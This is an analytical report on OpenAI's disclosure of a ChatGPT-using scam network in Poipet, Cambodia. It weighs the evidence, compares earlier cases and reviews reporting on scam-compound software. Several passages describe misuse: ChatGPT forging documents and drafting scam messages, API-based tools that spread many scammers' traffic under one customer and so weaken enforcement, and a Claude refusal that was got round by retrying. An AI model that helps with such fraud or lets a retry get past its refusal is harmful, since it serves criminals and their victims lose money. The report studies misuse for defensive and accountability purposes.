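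Information about the whole site is safer to share, especially with rescue groups or the embassies of workers' home countries, but it has to be specific. The committee classed 1,456 of its 3,553 requests as irregular because they lacked an address, contact details or the requester's identity, though it said the authorities were still investigating them. It also said that information it received did not count as a formal complaint requiring a criminal investigation. A technology company's tip might achieve little if it named only a town and some phone numbers.

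The job advertisements can be used to help people before they are trapped. Social media companies can remove the posts and look for similar ones, and officials in India can warn jobseekers about the job offer. Neither step puts anyone already inside at risk. But if ChatGPT gave a worker a rescue group's number, a manager might find it in the chat history. Survivors described constant surveillance at their desks, and Amnesty International heard of ten cases in which managers linked torture to escape plans or attempts to contact police, embassies or relatives.

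A ban does not free the workers, and it may also hurt them. Someone who has relied on ChatGPT to write in English will probably miss their quota without it, and managers in many compounds fine or beat workers who miss theirs. There is no public evidence that this happened in Poipet, where a manager might have given the workers another chatbot. OpenAI still had good reason to close the accounts, because the network would otherwise have gone on using ChatGPT to defraud people.

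## How much of OpenAI's account can be checked?

Outsiders can check very little of OpenAI's account directly. The company published a few images, but its post includes no conversations, phone numbers, web addresses or names of fake companies. No known outside source describes the same network, and independent investigations such as CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) cover the scam industry's use of American technology more generally. Readers must therefore judge each claim by its wording and by how OpenAI could have known it.

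### The claims from strongest to weakest

OpenAI's strongest claims are about what people typed into ChatGPT and what it produced. OpenAI holds those records, so it can tell whether somebody asked for a picture of a passport or a translation of a message about a fine, and it stated most of these findings without hedging. It also knows firsthand that it banned the accounts. WhatsApp and the organisations that received threat signals could confirm the parts that involved them, but none is known to have done so publicly.

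OpenAI was equally firm in calling the accounts a "coordinated network", but it inferred this and did not explain how. The inference matters because OpenAI's main lesson from the case is that one organised group may run several kinds of scam at once. Several gangs may share one site, and perhaps an internet connection, so the accounts could in principle have belonged to separate gangs that each ran a single scam. OpenAI noted that users across the network followed the same ping, zing and sting pattern, but it also sees that pattern in unrelated scams.

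The location is less certain. OpenAI said the network was "very likely" in Cambodia and "likely" in Poipet, but did not define these terms. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which American intelligence agencies use, defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. People understand such phrases differently, and there is no sign that OpenAI follows this scale. If it does, "likely" leaves a 20–45% chance that the network was somewhere other than Poipet.

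OpenAI did not say how it located the network. The advertisements for jobs in Poipet are one clue, although they could have been written elsewhere. OpenAI has explained its reasoning more fully in other cases. In February it reported that a few users in another Cambodian network had identified themselves as scam workers there, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. It linked a different set of accounts to China partly because the users wrote in simplified Chinese and were mostly active during mainland business hours. Those users connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, so connection records alone can be misleading.

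OpenAI said that public reporting had linked Poipet to scam compounds, and that the signs of trafficking were consistent with that reporting. It did not say that the Poipet network worked from a compound, though the references to detention and escape make this plausible.

The evidence for the number of targets is weaker still. OpenAI said the operation "may have interacted with hundreds of targets", based on the scammers' own communications. That estimate could be too high, because a worker might exaggerate to please a manager, or two workers might mention the same person under different names. It could also be too low, because OpenAI would not have seen targets whose messages never passed through ChatGPT. "Interacted" could include someone who replied once and then blocked the sender.

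The claims about money are the weakest. Some conversations mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses because it would have needed payment records or contact with the victims, which chat logs don't provide.

Scammers also invent people who make money. In a Cambodian case from October 2025, OpenAI described a WhatsApp group in which about half a dozen accounts discussed investing, one posing as the expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had written every part and translated the conversation from Chinese in a single block. OpenAI could see how the trick worked partly because the gang had unknowingly messaged one of the company's investigators. Someone who had only an excerpt from the ChatGPT account might have mistaken an invented investor for a real victim.

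### How the news coverage hardened the claims

Some of OpenAI's caution disappeared when news sites summarised the post.

| Subject | OpenAI | News coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and losses | "may have interacted with hundreds of targets"; some conversations mentioned individual losses of thousands of dollars | TechRadar: evidence of "hundreds" of victims losing "thousands of dollars" |
| Return of the scammers | "took steps to make it harder" for them to regain access | TechRadar: "blocking new registrations" |
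| Location | "likely" in or around Poipet | TechRadar: "operated out of Poipet"; The Record: "traced back to Poipet" |
| Type of operation | a "scam operation" | The Record: "scam centers" |

The first change is the most serious. TechRadar reported hundreds of victims by combining a possible number of targets with a few unverified losses, although it began the same sentence by saying that OpenAI could not tell how many people had fallen victim. The article credits The Hacker News, another security site, so the mistake may have come from summarising that site's summary.

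The short summary at the top of TechRadar's article refers to "blocking new registrations", but the text below it says, more accurately, that OpenAI made it difficult to open new accounts. "Blocking" suggests that the scammers couldn't come back. TechRadar also wrote that the group used ChatGPT to draft fraudulent emails, whereas OpenAI mentioned messaging services and social media but not email.

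The Record was more careful about the number of targets, which it gave in OpenAI's own words, but it described the location with more certainty than OpenAI did. Bitdefender's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* introduced the case with a general remark that cybercriminals use AI to defraud millions of people, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a claim about the Poipet network.

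All these articles rely on the same post, so they don't independently confirm its claims. Schneier, whose blog is widely read in the security field, also quoted OpenAI's description without adding evidence.

### Why nobody can work out the total losses

The victims' total losses equal the number of targets multiplied by the share who paid and the average loss per victim. OpenAI published a rough figure for the number of targets but no usable figures for the other two.

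Suppose there were 300 targets. The shares and average losses below are invented.

| Share of targets who paid | Number of victims | Total if the average loss was $500 | Total if it was $3,000 | Total if it was $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | $1,500 | $9,000 | $60,000 |
| 5% | 15 | $7,500 | $45,000 | $300,000 |
| 20% | 60 | $30,000 | $180,000 | $1,200,000 |

The highest total is 800 times the lowest. The conversations about individual losses narrow the range only slightly. If they were true, and at least two victims lost $2,000 or more each, the total was at least $4,000. That rules out the $1,500 in the top row, but the highest remaining total is still 160 times the lowest. The number of targets is also uncertain, since "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900.

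TechRadar's wording implies that every target paid. With 300 targets and an average loss of $3,000, the total would be $900,000 if all of them paid and $45,000 if 5% did.

The losses mentioned in the chats may also be larger than average, because workers probably talk more about a victim who paid $5,000 than about one who paid a $40 activation fee. National loss figures can't be used to estimate this network's average, because they don't separate its victims from everyone else's.

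### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts, how long they had been active, which models they used, how many of their requests ChatGPT refused, or when WhatsApp's lead arrived.

The missing dates make it impossible to judge how quickly OpenAI acted. The bans could have come at any time from January to July 2026. The system worked fairly well if the accounts were a few weeks old and OpenAI closed them soon after hearing from WhatsApp, but a year of use would have given the scammers plenty of time to find victims first. A commenter on Schneier's blog asked how long the operation had used ChatGPT and how much it had paid OpenAI in subscriptions, and both questions remain open. The commenter also asked why OpenAI had needed WhatsApp to alert it. A reasonable answer is that WhatsApp can see patterns of contact that OpenAI can't.

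The number of requests ChatGPT refused, given alongside the total, would show whether its own safeguards had much effect. For example, 200 refusals would be encouraging out of 300 requests for forged documents, but not out of 20,000. Knowing which models the network used would help readers tell whether any weakness was in an old system or a current one.

Other threat reports include some of these details. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and names the families of models involved. Anthropic said it had banned 16 accounts in one Iranian surveillance case. In a Chinese case, it acknowledged that Claude had refused a request for a report on suppressing dissent but produced similar material when the user tried again. Anthropic did not give every detail for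 every case and, like OpenAI, was describing its own work. OpenAI also sometimes discloses refusals. In February, it reported that ChatGPT had refused to help plan a smear campaign against a Japanese politician.

OpenAI has not explained why it left these details out of the Poipet post. It may have wanted to protect ongoing investigations, because suspects who learn what the police know can destroy evidence or move. It also has reason not to teach scammers how to escape detection. In October 2025 OpenAI said that scammers very often tried to restart after a disruption and changed some of their behaviour. Some Cambodian users had told ChatGPT to remove em dashes from its text, possibly because people online were discussing them as a sign of AI writing.

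These are good reasons to withhold phone numbers that the police are still tracing, or the signals that led OpenAI from one account to the next. They are less convincing reasons to withhold the number of accounts or the month when WhatsApp's lead arrived, because the scammers already know roughly how many accounts they lost and when.

### How far to trust a company's account of itself

OpenAI chose what to publish about its own investigation. A successful case makes the company look vigilant, and outsiders would not notice if it left out an embarrassing detail.

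The same problem has come up with Anthropic. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a critic who complained that little of an Anthropic report on hacking could be verified. The critic expected it to include the internet addresses behind the attack, the dates of phishing emails and the tools the hackers used. The research firm Forrester is more sympathetic. In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, it argues that AI companies deserve some credit for publishing these reports, even if some of their motives are self-serving, and that it is unfair to hold them to the standard of the best security companies.

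Forrester has a point about the format, since a romance scam leaves fewer technical traces than a computer break-in. But OpenAI should still have included basic figures, which require no security expertise.

There is little reason to suspect that OpenAI invented the case. It credited WhatsApp with the lead and said it could not verify the losses, although a bigger number would have made the case more striking. The more realistic worry is that OpenAI left out facts, in which case even a fully accurate post could give a misleading impression of how well its safeguards worked.

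### What an outside check would need

Names and addresses that exist outside ChatGPT are the easiest details to check, and OpenAI has published some in earlier cases. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), about a fake-job scam that probably came from Cambodia, named two supposed employers that public reports had already described as alleged scams. One of the gang's text messages had also reached an OpenAI investigator's phone. In February OpenAI reported that the Cambodian scammers who posed as lawyers had invented at least six law firms, and that the FBI and at least one impersonated firm had issued public warnings about the scam. If OpenAI named a fake trading platform from the Poipet case, victims could recognise it and come forward.

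Outside evidence can also show that an operation reached few people. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against the Japanese politician, but according to a status report the user shared later, the campaign went ahead anyway. OpenAI found one of the report's hashtags on several websites, which supported the user's story. But most of the posts had got little or no attention, and no video on a related YouTube channel had more than four views. A similar search in the Poipet case might confirm the scams but find very few victims, or it might find far more than the chats suggest.

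To check the losses, an analyst would need to know which bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets received the money. Many cryptocurrencies record payments on a public ledger, so an analyst with the wallet addresses could add up what came in. Some of those payments might be the gang moving its own money, so the analyst would need to compare them with victims' complaints. Getting bank records would normally require help from the police.

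OpenAI could let an independent reviewer read a random sample of the records in confidence to check the location and the links between accounts. The reviewer could test whether the accounts belonged to one group and whether OpenAI had banned anyone by mistake, then publish totals and error rates without naming workers or victims. WhatsApp could separately confirm when it sent the lead and whether the accounts it had found matched OpenAI's.

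## Was this case different from earlier ones?

The Poipet case mostly resembled earlier ones. OpenAI had described at least nine scam networks since February 2025, most of them probably in Cambodia, and their scammers had used ChatGPT for much the same work. The Poipet network stood out for the range of its schemes and for the detail about possible trafficking.

### The cases of 2025

OpenAI's first published scam case, *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), concerned Chinese-speaking users who appeared to be in Cambodia. They replied to social media posts, some of them months or years old, by men who seemed to be over 40, often in the medical professions and often posting about golf. The scammers used profile pictures of young women, at least some copied from real models or influencers. Within days, they usually suggested moving to a more private messaging app. They then became affectionate, and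 later boasted of investment profits made on the advice of a relative in finance.

The users had ChatGPT write the public comments, but they more often used it to translate the later chats between Chinese and either Japanese or English. Many attempts failed. Some targets called the approach a scam or told the sender to leave them alone, and some public comments got no response. Transactions of thousands of dollars came up in other conversations, but OpenAI could not confirm them.

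OpenAI has not said how it found this network. It banned the accounts and then shared its findings with other companies, according to OpenAI's full report for that month. Meta investigated and concluded that the activity seemed to come from a newly established compound in Cambodia.

In the same report, OpenAI described the fake-review task scam that it began investigating after a tip from Meta. Those scammers mainly translated between Urdu and English. A "recruiter" advertised remote work at rates such as $300 for a few hours a day, and a "mentor" then trained the target. If the target couldn't afford the activation fee, the mentor suggested borrowing from friends or family. OpenAI thought few targets paid, because many were sceptical and the mentors often had to ask why someone had stopped replying.

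The investigation of "Wrong Number", published in June 2025, drew partly on a text message that scammers had sent to a batch of British phone numbers, including an OpenAI investigator's. OpenAI found sellers who charged less than $10 for a thousand TikTok "likes", but the scammers offered more than $5 for just one, over 500 times the market price. ChatGPT does not appear to have written the first WhatsApp messages, which were generic greetings. The scammers used it mostly to translate individual conversations between Chinese and languages including German, Swahili and Haitian Creole.

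Some "employees" demanded refunds, which suggests they had paid. Others defended the companies on social media, perhaps because some of the companies reportedly used new recruits' joining fees to pay existing members just enough to keep them involved.

In August 2025, Meta said it had worked with OpenAI to disrupt scams run from a criminal centre in Cambodia (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Security Affairs' *WhatsApp cracks down on 6.8M scam accounts in global takedown* lists paid likes and scooter rentals among the schemes. One of the fake employers in "Wrong Number" was also a scooter company, so Meta was probably describing that operation.

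OpenAI's October 2025 report covered at least two more networks in Cambodia, one in Myanmar and one in Nigeria. The Cambodian and Nigerian scammers posed as investment firms. The Nigerian group asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with social media ads, and had it check proposed ads against a platform's published rules. WhatsApp banned the investment groups of the Cambodian gang that had messaged an OpenAI investigator, and the gang told targets that a competitor had falsely reported it. OpenAI gave no estimate of victims or losses in any of these cases.

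### The dating service and the law firms

The two scam cases in the February 2026 report were more elaborate. In "Date Bait", scammers probably based in Cambodia ran a fake dating and escort service for Indonesian men. They bought social media advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements linked to an AI chatbot presented as a flirtatious "receptionist", which asked the man to choose from a menu of women and relationships and then directed him to Telegram.

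There, workers used ChatGPT, alongside automated messages, to continue the conversation and invited the man to join a dating platform. The platform's news feed showed AI-generated messages congratulating imaginary clients on their prizes. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete a series of "missions" that cost more each time, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. The scammers called the final, largest payment the "kill", and they blocked a victim once he had sent as much as he could.

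Early in its case study, OpenAI said the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", a claim repeated in a Reuters report by Sophia (2026). In the section on impact, OpenAI was more cautious, saying only that the scammers' own messages suggested they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, and that it could not verify this. The figures are compatible, since 300 victims a month and $3,000 a day, for example, would mean an average loss of about $300. But they all depend on what the scammers wrote, so the more cautious wording is more reliable.

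"False Witness", also probably run from Cambodia, was a recovery scam, which targets people who have already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers who could get the money back, and falsely said that the International Criminal Court was supervising their work. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered everything, but then asked for a 15% "service fee" before the victim could receive the supposedly recovered money.

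These users most often had ChatGPT translate messages, sometimes asking for a reply in American English or in a lawyer's style. Some also made fake attorney registration records and a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. The scammers' messages suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses either. Still, the FBI's public warning about the scam is stronger outside evidence than anything published about Poipet.

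| Published | Scheme | Likely origin | How OpenAI found it | Main reported uses of ChatGPT | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Romance-baiting | Cambodia | Not disclosed | Translating chats, writing social media comments | Chats mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars |
| February 2025 | Task scam with fake reviews | Cambodia | Tip from Meta | Translating chats | Some victims seem to have paid |
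| June 2025 | Task scam ("Wrong Number") | Cambodia | Partly through a text to an investigator | Translating chats, writing job offers | Refund demands and public complaints |
| October 2025 | Investment scams, at least two networks | Cambodia | One gang texted an investigator | Personas, messages, translation | None published |
| October 2025 | Scam centre, schemes not specified | Myanmar | Not disclosed | Scam content, office work | None published |
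| October 2025 | Investment scam | Nigeria | Not disclosed | Messages, web content, advice on advertising | None published |
| February 2026 | Fake dating service ("Date Bait") | Cambodia | Not disclosed | Advertisements, chatbot, messages, office work | Possibly hundreds of victims a month, unverified |
| February 2026 | Fake law firms ("False Witness") | Cambodia | Not disclosed | Translating chats, forged credentials | Unverified losses of thousands of dollars each; FBI warning |
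| July 2026 | Romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams | Cambodia (Poipet) | Lead from WhatsApp | Messages, translation, forged documents, office work | Possibly hundreds of targets; unverified losses |

### What stayed the same

Translation was the main use in both February 2025 cases, and also in "Wrong Number" and "False Witness". In October 2025, OpenAI said that most of the scammers' interactions with ChatGPT were relatively simple tasks like translation. It did not rank the uses in "Date Bait" or the Poipet case, but both included translation.

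In "Wrong Number", the users typically alternated between translating a target's message into Chinese and translating their reply back. If a target sends 50 messages and gets 50 replies, the scammer needs 100 translations but only one persona and perhaps one forged certificate. Translation would therefore dominate the records even if the certificate did more to persuade the target.

At least eight of the ten networks in the table likely originated in Cambodia. Many of the users also seem to have been working for Chinese-speaking bosses. But the targets ranged from Japanese speakers to Indonesians, and the networks switched languages easily.

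Meta's companies also helped in more than one of these cases, but OpenAI has credited them with the initial lead in only two, the fake-review scam and Poipet. In the first romance-baiting case, OpenAI gave information to Meta. By October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues were reporting that the two companies had exchanged information that helped each investigate further.

### What changed

Forged documents were a change from the 2025 cases, but the Poipet network was not the first to make them with ChatGPT. OpenAI reported the forged bar association card in "False Witness" five months before its Poipet post, though the order of publication may be misleading because both networks could have been forging documents at the same time. The Poipet scammers made a wider range of documents.

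The mixture of scams was partly new. The romance-baiting network of February 2025 had already combined romance with investment, and "Date Bait" combined a dating service with the paid missions of a task scam. In both cases, one scheme led the target into the next. The Poipet network also ran largely unrelated schemes, such as fake casino bonuses and fake police fines. None of the earlier case studies describes such a varied set, but OpenAI regards such mixtures as typical, so earlier networks may have been more varied than the published accounts suggest.

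The clearest difference is the evidence about the workers. The Poipet post has a separate section on signs of trafficking. In the 2025 cases, OpenAI focused on what the scammers did to targets. In the two cases from February 2026, it compared the activity with public reporting on Chinese-led scam operations in Cambodia but did not discuss trafficking in the networks themselves. It is impossible to tell whether earlier networks treated their workers better, kept records about them elsewhere, or left similar traces that OpenAI didn't publish.

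Scammers had used ChatGPT for office work before the Poipet case. The Myanmar centre reported in October 2025 had used it to organise schedules, draft internal announcements, manage accounts, and assign workers to desks and dormitories. Some users there also asked about the criminal penalties for online scamming. The dormitory assignments suggest that workers lived on site, but they are much weaker evidence of coercion than a record of fines.

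"Date Bait" also used ChatGPT for office work. Its users translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and tracked the performance of departments such as "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team". They had ChatGPT produce daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in the final payment. OpenAI noted in the Poipet post that earlier networks had used ChatGPT for administrative work.

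### Old methods with new tools

OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that most scammers were fitting AI into existing methods rather than building new methods around it. It said all the scam operations it had banned that year had used AI primarily to work faster and on a larger scale. Nimmo and colleagues reached the same conclusion about other kinds of misuse, including hacking.

One test of this judgement is whether the 2026 scams could have run without AI. "False Witness" clearly could have, because fraudsters were pretending to recover lost money before chatbots existed, and a competent translator with image-editing software could have done what ChatGPT did. The same is true of the Poipet schemes.

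"Date Bait" differed from most of the other cases because it included a chatbot. In those cases, a worker copied text into ChatGPT, read the result and sent it to the target. The "Date Bait" scammers also connected their own software to OpenAI's models through an API, which lets a program send text and receive replies without anyone typing. The software could keep a conversation going while no worker was watching.

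Using a chatbot as the receptionist could save a gang a lot of labour. Suppose an advertisement brings in 1,000 men and each spends ten minutes with the receptionist. Workers would need about 167 hours for those chats, or roughly 14 twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot can handle many of them at once, so workers spend almost no time on most of the men who lose interest. The gang can then attract many more people who are unlikely to pay. OpenAI did not publish how many conversations the chatbot had, so the size of the saving is unknown.

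But the scam's plot was old. A flattering stranger won the target's trust, a mentor set tasks that cost more each time, and the scammers took whatever was left through invented fees. The feed of congratulations also had a manual predecessor in a WhatsApp group, where one of the Cambodian gangs from October 2025 wrote every investor's messages. An ordinary scripted bot could have handled the receptionist's menu and promotional code, but it could not have flirted convincingly in free conversation. Human workers still ran much of the Telegram stage, and the mentor who pressed for money used ChatGPT to write and translate messages.

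OpenAI's judgement therefore still holds for the schemes themselves, but it fits the work described in "Date Bait" less well. The chatbot in that case did more than help a worker write faster; it did a job that someone would otherwise have done. OpenAI called the mixture of manual prompting and automation unusual, and there is no sign of a similar chatbot in the Poipet post. The "Date Bait" case was more sophisticated but came first, so the two cases don't show a steady progression towards automation.

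The judgement also covers only what OpenAI could see. Nimmo and colleagues found that groups misusing ChatGPT increasingly combined it with other companies' models. A gang that wanted to automate a whole scam could run a model on its own computers, where no AI company would be monitoring the conversations. The networks OpenAI catches may therefore be less automated than scam networks in general.

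### Why the cases can't show a trend

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. In February 2026 it said it had taken down "many" scam operations over the previous year, including various attempted romance scams, but described only some of them. The published cases may be unusually large, well documented or useful for making a point.

The published cases clearly cover a very small part of the scam industry, so the number of scam networks in each publication reveals little. The publications included two networks in February 2025, one in June, at least four in October, two in February 2026, none in June and one in July. The June 2025 report by Nimmo and colleagues included one likely Cambodian task scam among its ten cases. WhatsApp banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, although accounts and networks are different units.

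The gap in June 2026 is also poor evidence of a decline. That month's report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covered only propaganda by two groups of accounts that were probably Chinese. OpenAI may have banned the Poipet network by then and been waiting to publish the case.

The number of known cases can also rise because detection improves. If 100 scam networks used ChatGPT in each of two years, and OpenAI found five in the first year and ten in the second, known cases would double even though misuse had stayed the same. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had strengthened its ability to detect scams, so some increase in known cases would be expected for that reason alone.

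The way leads arrive can also skew which cases are published. A tip from WhatsApp concerns scammers who use WhatsApp, and investigators who have studied Cambodian gangs may find it easier to recognise another one. Cambodia's large share of the published cases fits independent evidence about its scam industry, but it doesn't measure the country's share of all scams that use ChatGPT.

OpenAI does not appear to have published another scam case between the Poipet post and early December 2026. Its August case involved Russian accounts promoting a think tank and pro-Kremlin material, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In October it reported Russian and Iranian influence operations that used false identities, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot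 Mutiny, 2026). Scammers may well have kept using ChatGPT during those months, whether or not OpenAI caught them.

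## What do other sources show about AI in scam compounds?

Reporters, researchers and former captives have described scammers elsewhere in Southeast Asia, largely in Myanmar and the Philippines, using ChatGPT and similar tools, mostly for the same tasks that OpenAI reported in Poipet. They have also described software with built-in AI models, which scammers can use without opening ChatGPT.

### The Associated Press and FRONTLINE investigation

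The widest-ranging evidence is in *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), which the Associated Press published on 30 June, a month before OpenAI's post. The news agency worked with FRONTLINE, a documentary series on the American broadcaster PBS. The reporters used tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photos from scam centres, and interviewed 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers.

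The reporters also studied internet traffic from four compounds in Myanmar. Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* describes a sample of 202,013 connections from commercially available advertising data that the anti-trafficking group International Justice Mission had obtained. Each record gave a device's location and internet address, so the reporters could work out which company carried the traffic. An American-registered company carried about one connection in five. These records can't show whether anyone was using ChatGPT, so the findings about AI depend on the leaked files, the interviews and a separate analysis of the scammers' software.

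One of the scammers was Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to the Tai Chang compound in Myanmar. He posed online as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and had four days to make each target fall in love, while the "chatter" in The Jakarta Post's account had three or four. He said that on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once across dozens of profiles, while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. Associated Press' *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026) includes a picture of him holding a photograph of injuries from a beating that he said was for underperformance. He later paid 500,000 rupees, about $5,300, for his release, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of reported harms from AI.

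Koorimannil smuggled out records showing that he had targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month. The figure includes people who never paid, although the Associated Press calls them all victims. That is almost 1,700 people a day, or more than two a minute in a twelve-hour shift. If he had started conversations with 100 new people every day, he would have talked to about 3,000 of them, or 6%. Most of the 50,000 probably got little more than an opening message.

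The conversations would have been hard to manage by hand. Answering 100 people once an hour leaves 36 seconds for each, including the time to read a message that might be in Turkish or Polish. Koorimannil managed them with KT, a program with built-in AI models.

### What the software did

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies security threats, examined KT and a second set of tools called 007TG. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), published in February, presents the results. Di Girolamo worked with Erika Kinetz, who wrote the Associated Press story, so the two publications don't confirm each other independently. Di Girolamo and Kinetz learned about the tools by interviewing scammers in compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines. C4ADS then studied the makers' websites, company records and, where it could, the programs' code.

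KT's main product translates conversations in over 100 languages inside the scammer's chat window. It can also translate saved chats into Chinese, so a Chinese-speaking manager can check what a worker has been saying. The program's menus come in more than a dozen languages, including Burmese, Nepali, Amharic and Oromo, which suggests that its makers expected workers from poorer countries. Di Girolamo argues that translation has widened the pool of both potential recruits and targets, because workers no longer need to speak the targets' language.

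KT also includes a role-playing chatbot. A worker can give it information about a profession, which it uses in later replies. A scammer who left school at 14 could then answer a question about marine engineering well enough to keep posing as an engineer. Three other chatbots in the program search the web, take bug reports and answer general questions.

C4ADS examined two of the 13 products in the 007TG suite. SCRM Champion collected messages from 15 platforms on one screen, wrote automatic replies and suggested what to send next. It also kept a record of each target. According to a 2024 job advertisement for a programmer to build it, the software was meant to let users check whether a colleague had already talked to the same person. Sales teams use similar records to avoid calling a customer twice. In a scam, the records would make it easier to hand a target from one worker to the next.

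The other product, CloudSeven, let employers watch workers' screens remotely, take screenshots at random and record working hours. Its makers advertised AI-written reports on each worker's behaviour. SCRM Champion's makers also promised performance reports and an analysis of how the emotions in a target's replies changed over time. A manager could use this information to see which workers were winning targets' trust and to decide which to punish.

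The Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* says ChatGPT played the most prominent role in the two suites, followed by Google's Gemini. The evidence for each model varies:

| Product and function | AI models or services | How C4ADS identified them |
|---|---|---|
| KT: translation | ChatGPT, Google Translate, DeepL and the South Korean service Papago | The maker's description of the product |
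| KT: role-playing chatbot | OpenAI's GPT-4 | C4ADS asked the chatbot |
| SCRM Champion: automatic replies | OpenAI models, version unknown, and possibly others | The maker's list of outside services |
| CloudSeven: worker monitoring | Connections to over 20 models and providers, including OpenAI, Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and China's DeepSeek | The program's code, which did not show whether the monitoring used any of them |

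### How far the C4ADS findings go

A chatbot's answer about which model it runs on is weak evidence. Models sometimes give the wrong name, and a developer can instruct one to give any name. KT's makers might have wanted customers to think a cheaper model was GPT-4. But the other evidence that KT used OpenAI's technology doesn't depend on the chatbot's answer.

The list of models in CloudSeven is firmer evidence, but it shows only which models the program could connect to. Programmers often copy long lists of connections from ready-made code, so a listed model may never have been used. Di Girolamo acknowledges that C4ADS couldn't tell which models, if any, CloudSeven used to monitor computers. The claim that American AI helps managers watch captives is therefore less certain than the claim that it helps workers translate.

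C4ADS could see only the part of KT and CloudSeven that runs on the user's computer, and encryption hid most of SCRM Champion's code. C4ADS also could not find out who owned KT. The company that supposedly ran it does not appear in Singapore's business register. In December 2025, 007TG shut down, saying that hackers had crippled its systems, and its websites disappeared. Archived copies remain, but researchers can no longer study the live service.

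It is also hard to tell how many of the customers were criminals. Exporters have honest reasons to translate messages, answer customers automatically and track sales leads, and many offices monitor staff. Associated Press reporters accept that the software has legitimate uses. The company that C4ADS believes ran 007TG presented itself publicly as a Singaporean marketing firm called HiSeven, and the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud offered both products that C4ADS examined.

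Di Girolamo cites the makers' secrecy, their marketing and features that hide a user's identity as reasons to suspect they were courting scammers. KT's websites, for example, carried testimonials from apparently invented customers, with photographs taken from other people's LinkedIn profiles. The testimonials are good evidence of dishonest advertising but weak evidence of who bought the product. The interviews with scammers who used the tools are better evidence of that, although they don't establish what share of all customers were scammers.

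At the reporters' request, the cryptocurrency analysis firm TRM Labs traced payments and found that scammers who bought the tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) reports that wallet records linked 007TG alone to at least four known scam networks, which had received at least $75 million between them. Nobody knows how much of that money the software helped them steal. A gang that bought 007TG also had workers, fake investment sites and people to launder the proceeds, so it might have taken nearly as much with a different program.

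### Reaching a model without a ChatGPT account

A scammer who types into ChatGPT usually has an account with OpenAI, which can examine the conversations and close the account. A scammer who uses KT has an account with KT instead, and the program sends the scammer's text to a model through an API, as the "Date Bait" gang's own software did. Scammers could buy KT or 007TG already connected to a model, and might not know which company's model wrote the replies.

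Suppose 40 gangs each give 50 workers a program of this kind, and its maker has a single account with an AI company. The AI company then has all 2,000 scammers under one business customer. It can still look for suspicious text, but it's harder to spot one person using several personas when every gang's messages arrive under the same customer's name, perhaps mixed with messages from honest exporters. A software maker can label each user's messages so that the AI company can tell them apart, but one that sells to criminals has little reason to do so.

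Closing the software maker's account would cut off all 2,000 workers at once, far more than banning one worker does, but the effect might not last. CloudSeven's code already had connections to over 20 models and providers, and SCRM Champion used a service that makes it easy to switch between models. Some of the models on CloudSeven's list, such as Llama, are also free to download, so a software maker could run one without an account.

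Translation is even harder to cut off, because KT could also send text to Google Translate, DeepL or Papago. In the cases OpenAI has published, scammers used ChatGPT most often for translation. Di Girolamo suggests that translation companies track the volume and origin of requests for signs of scamming, and that AI companies check who is behind an account before granting API access.

### How OpenAI and Google replied

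OpenAI and Google told the Associated Press they had robust programmes to stop scammers from abusing their tools. OpenAI said it had used the reporters' information to identify and ban three accounts that were using its models to support online scams. The reporters found no evidence that the technology companies had broken the law, but they questioned how vigorously the companies enforced their own rules.

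Banning three accounts would hardly have affected an industry with hundreds of thousands of people in it if the accounts belonged to individual workers, but it could have interrupted many gangs at once if one belonged to the maker of a program like KT. In the statement reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI did not say which was the case. The statement does show that outsiders could find misuse that OpenAI had not yet stopped, as WhatsApp did in the Poipet case.

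### Okindo's four months at KK Park

Some gangs use ordinary chatbots instead of specialised software. Duncan Okindo, the Kenyan who told Reuters about posing as a wealthy investor, said many workers in his compound used the free version of ChatGPT.

Okindo had accepted a customer service job in Bangkok. He said kidnappers seized him at the airport and took him across the border to KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, where he worked in a room with hundreds of other forced labourers. His bosses wanted him to persuade at least two American estate agents a day to deposit money for fake cryptocurrency investments. They gave him a script for each day of the week-long scam, including when to discuss property and when to bring up cryptocurrency.

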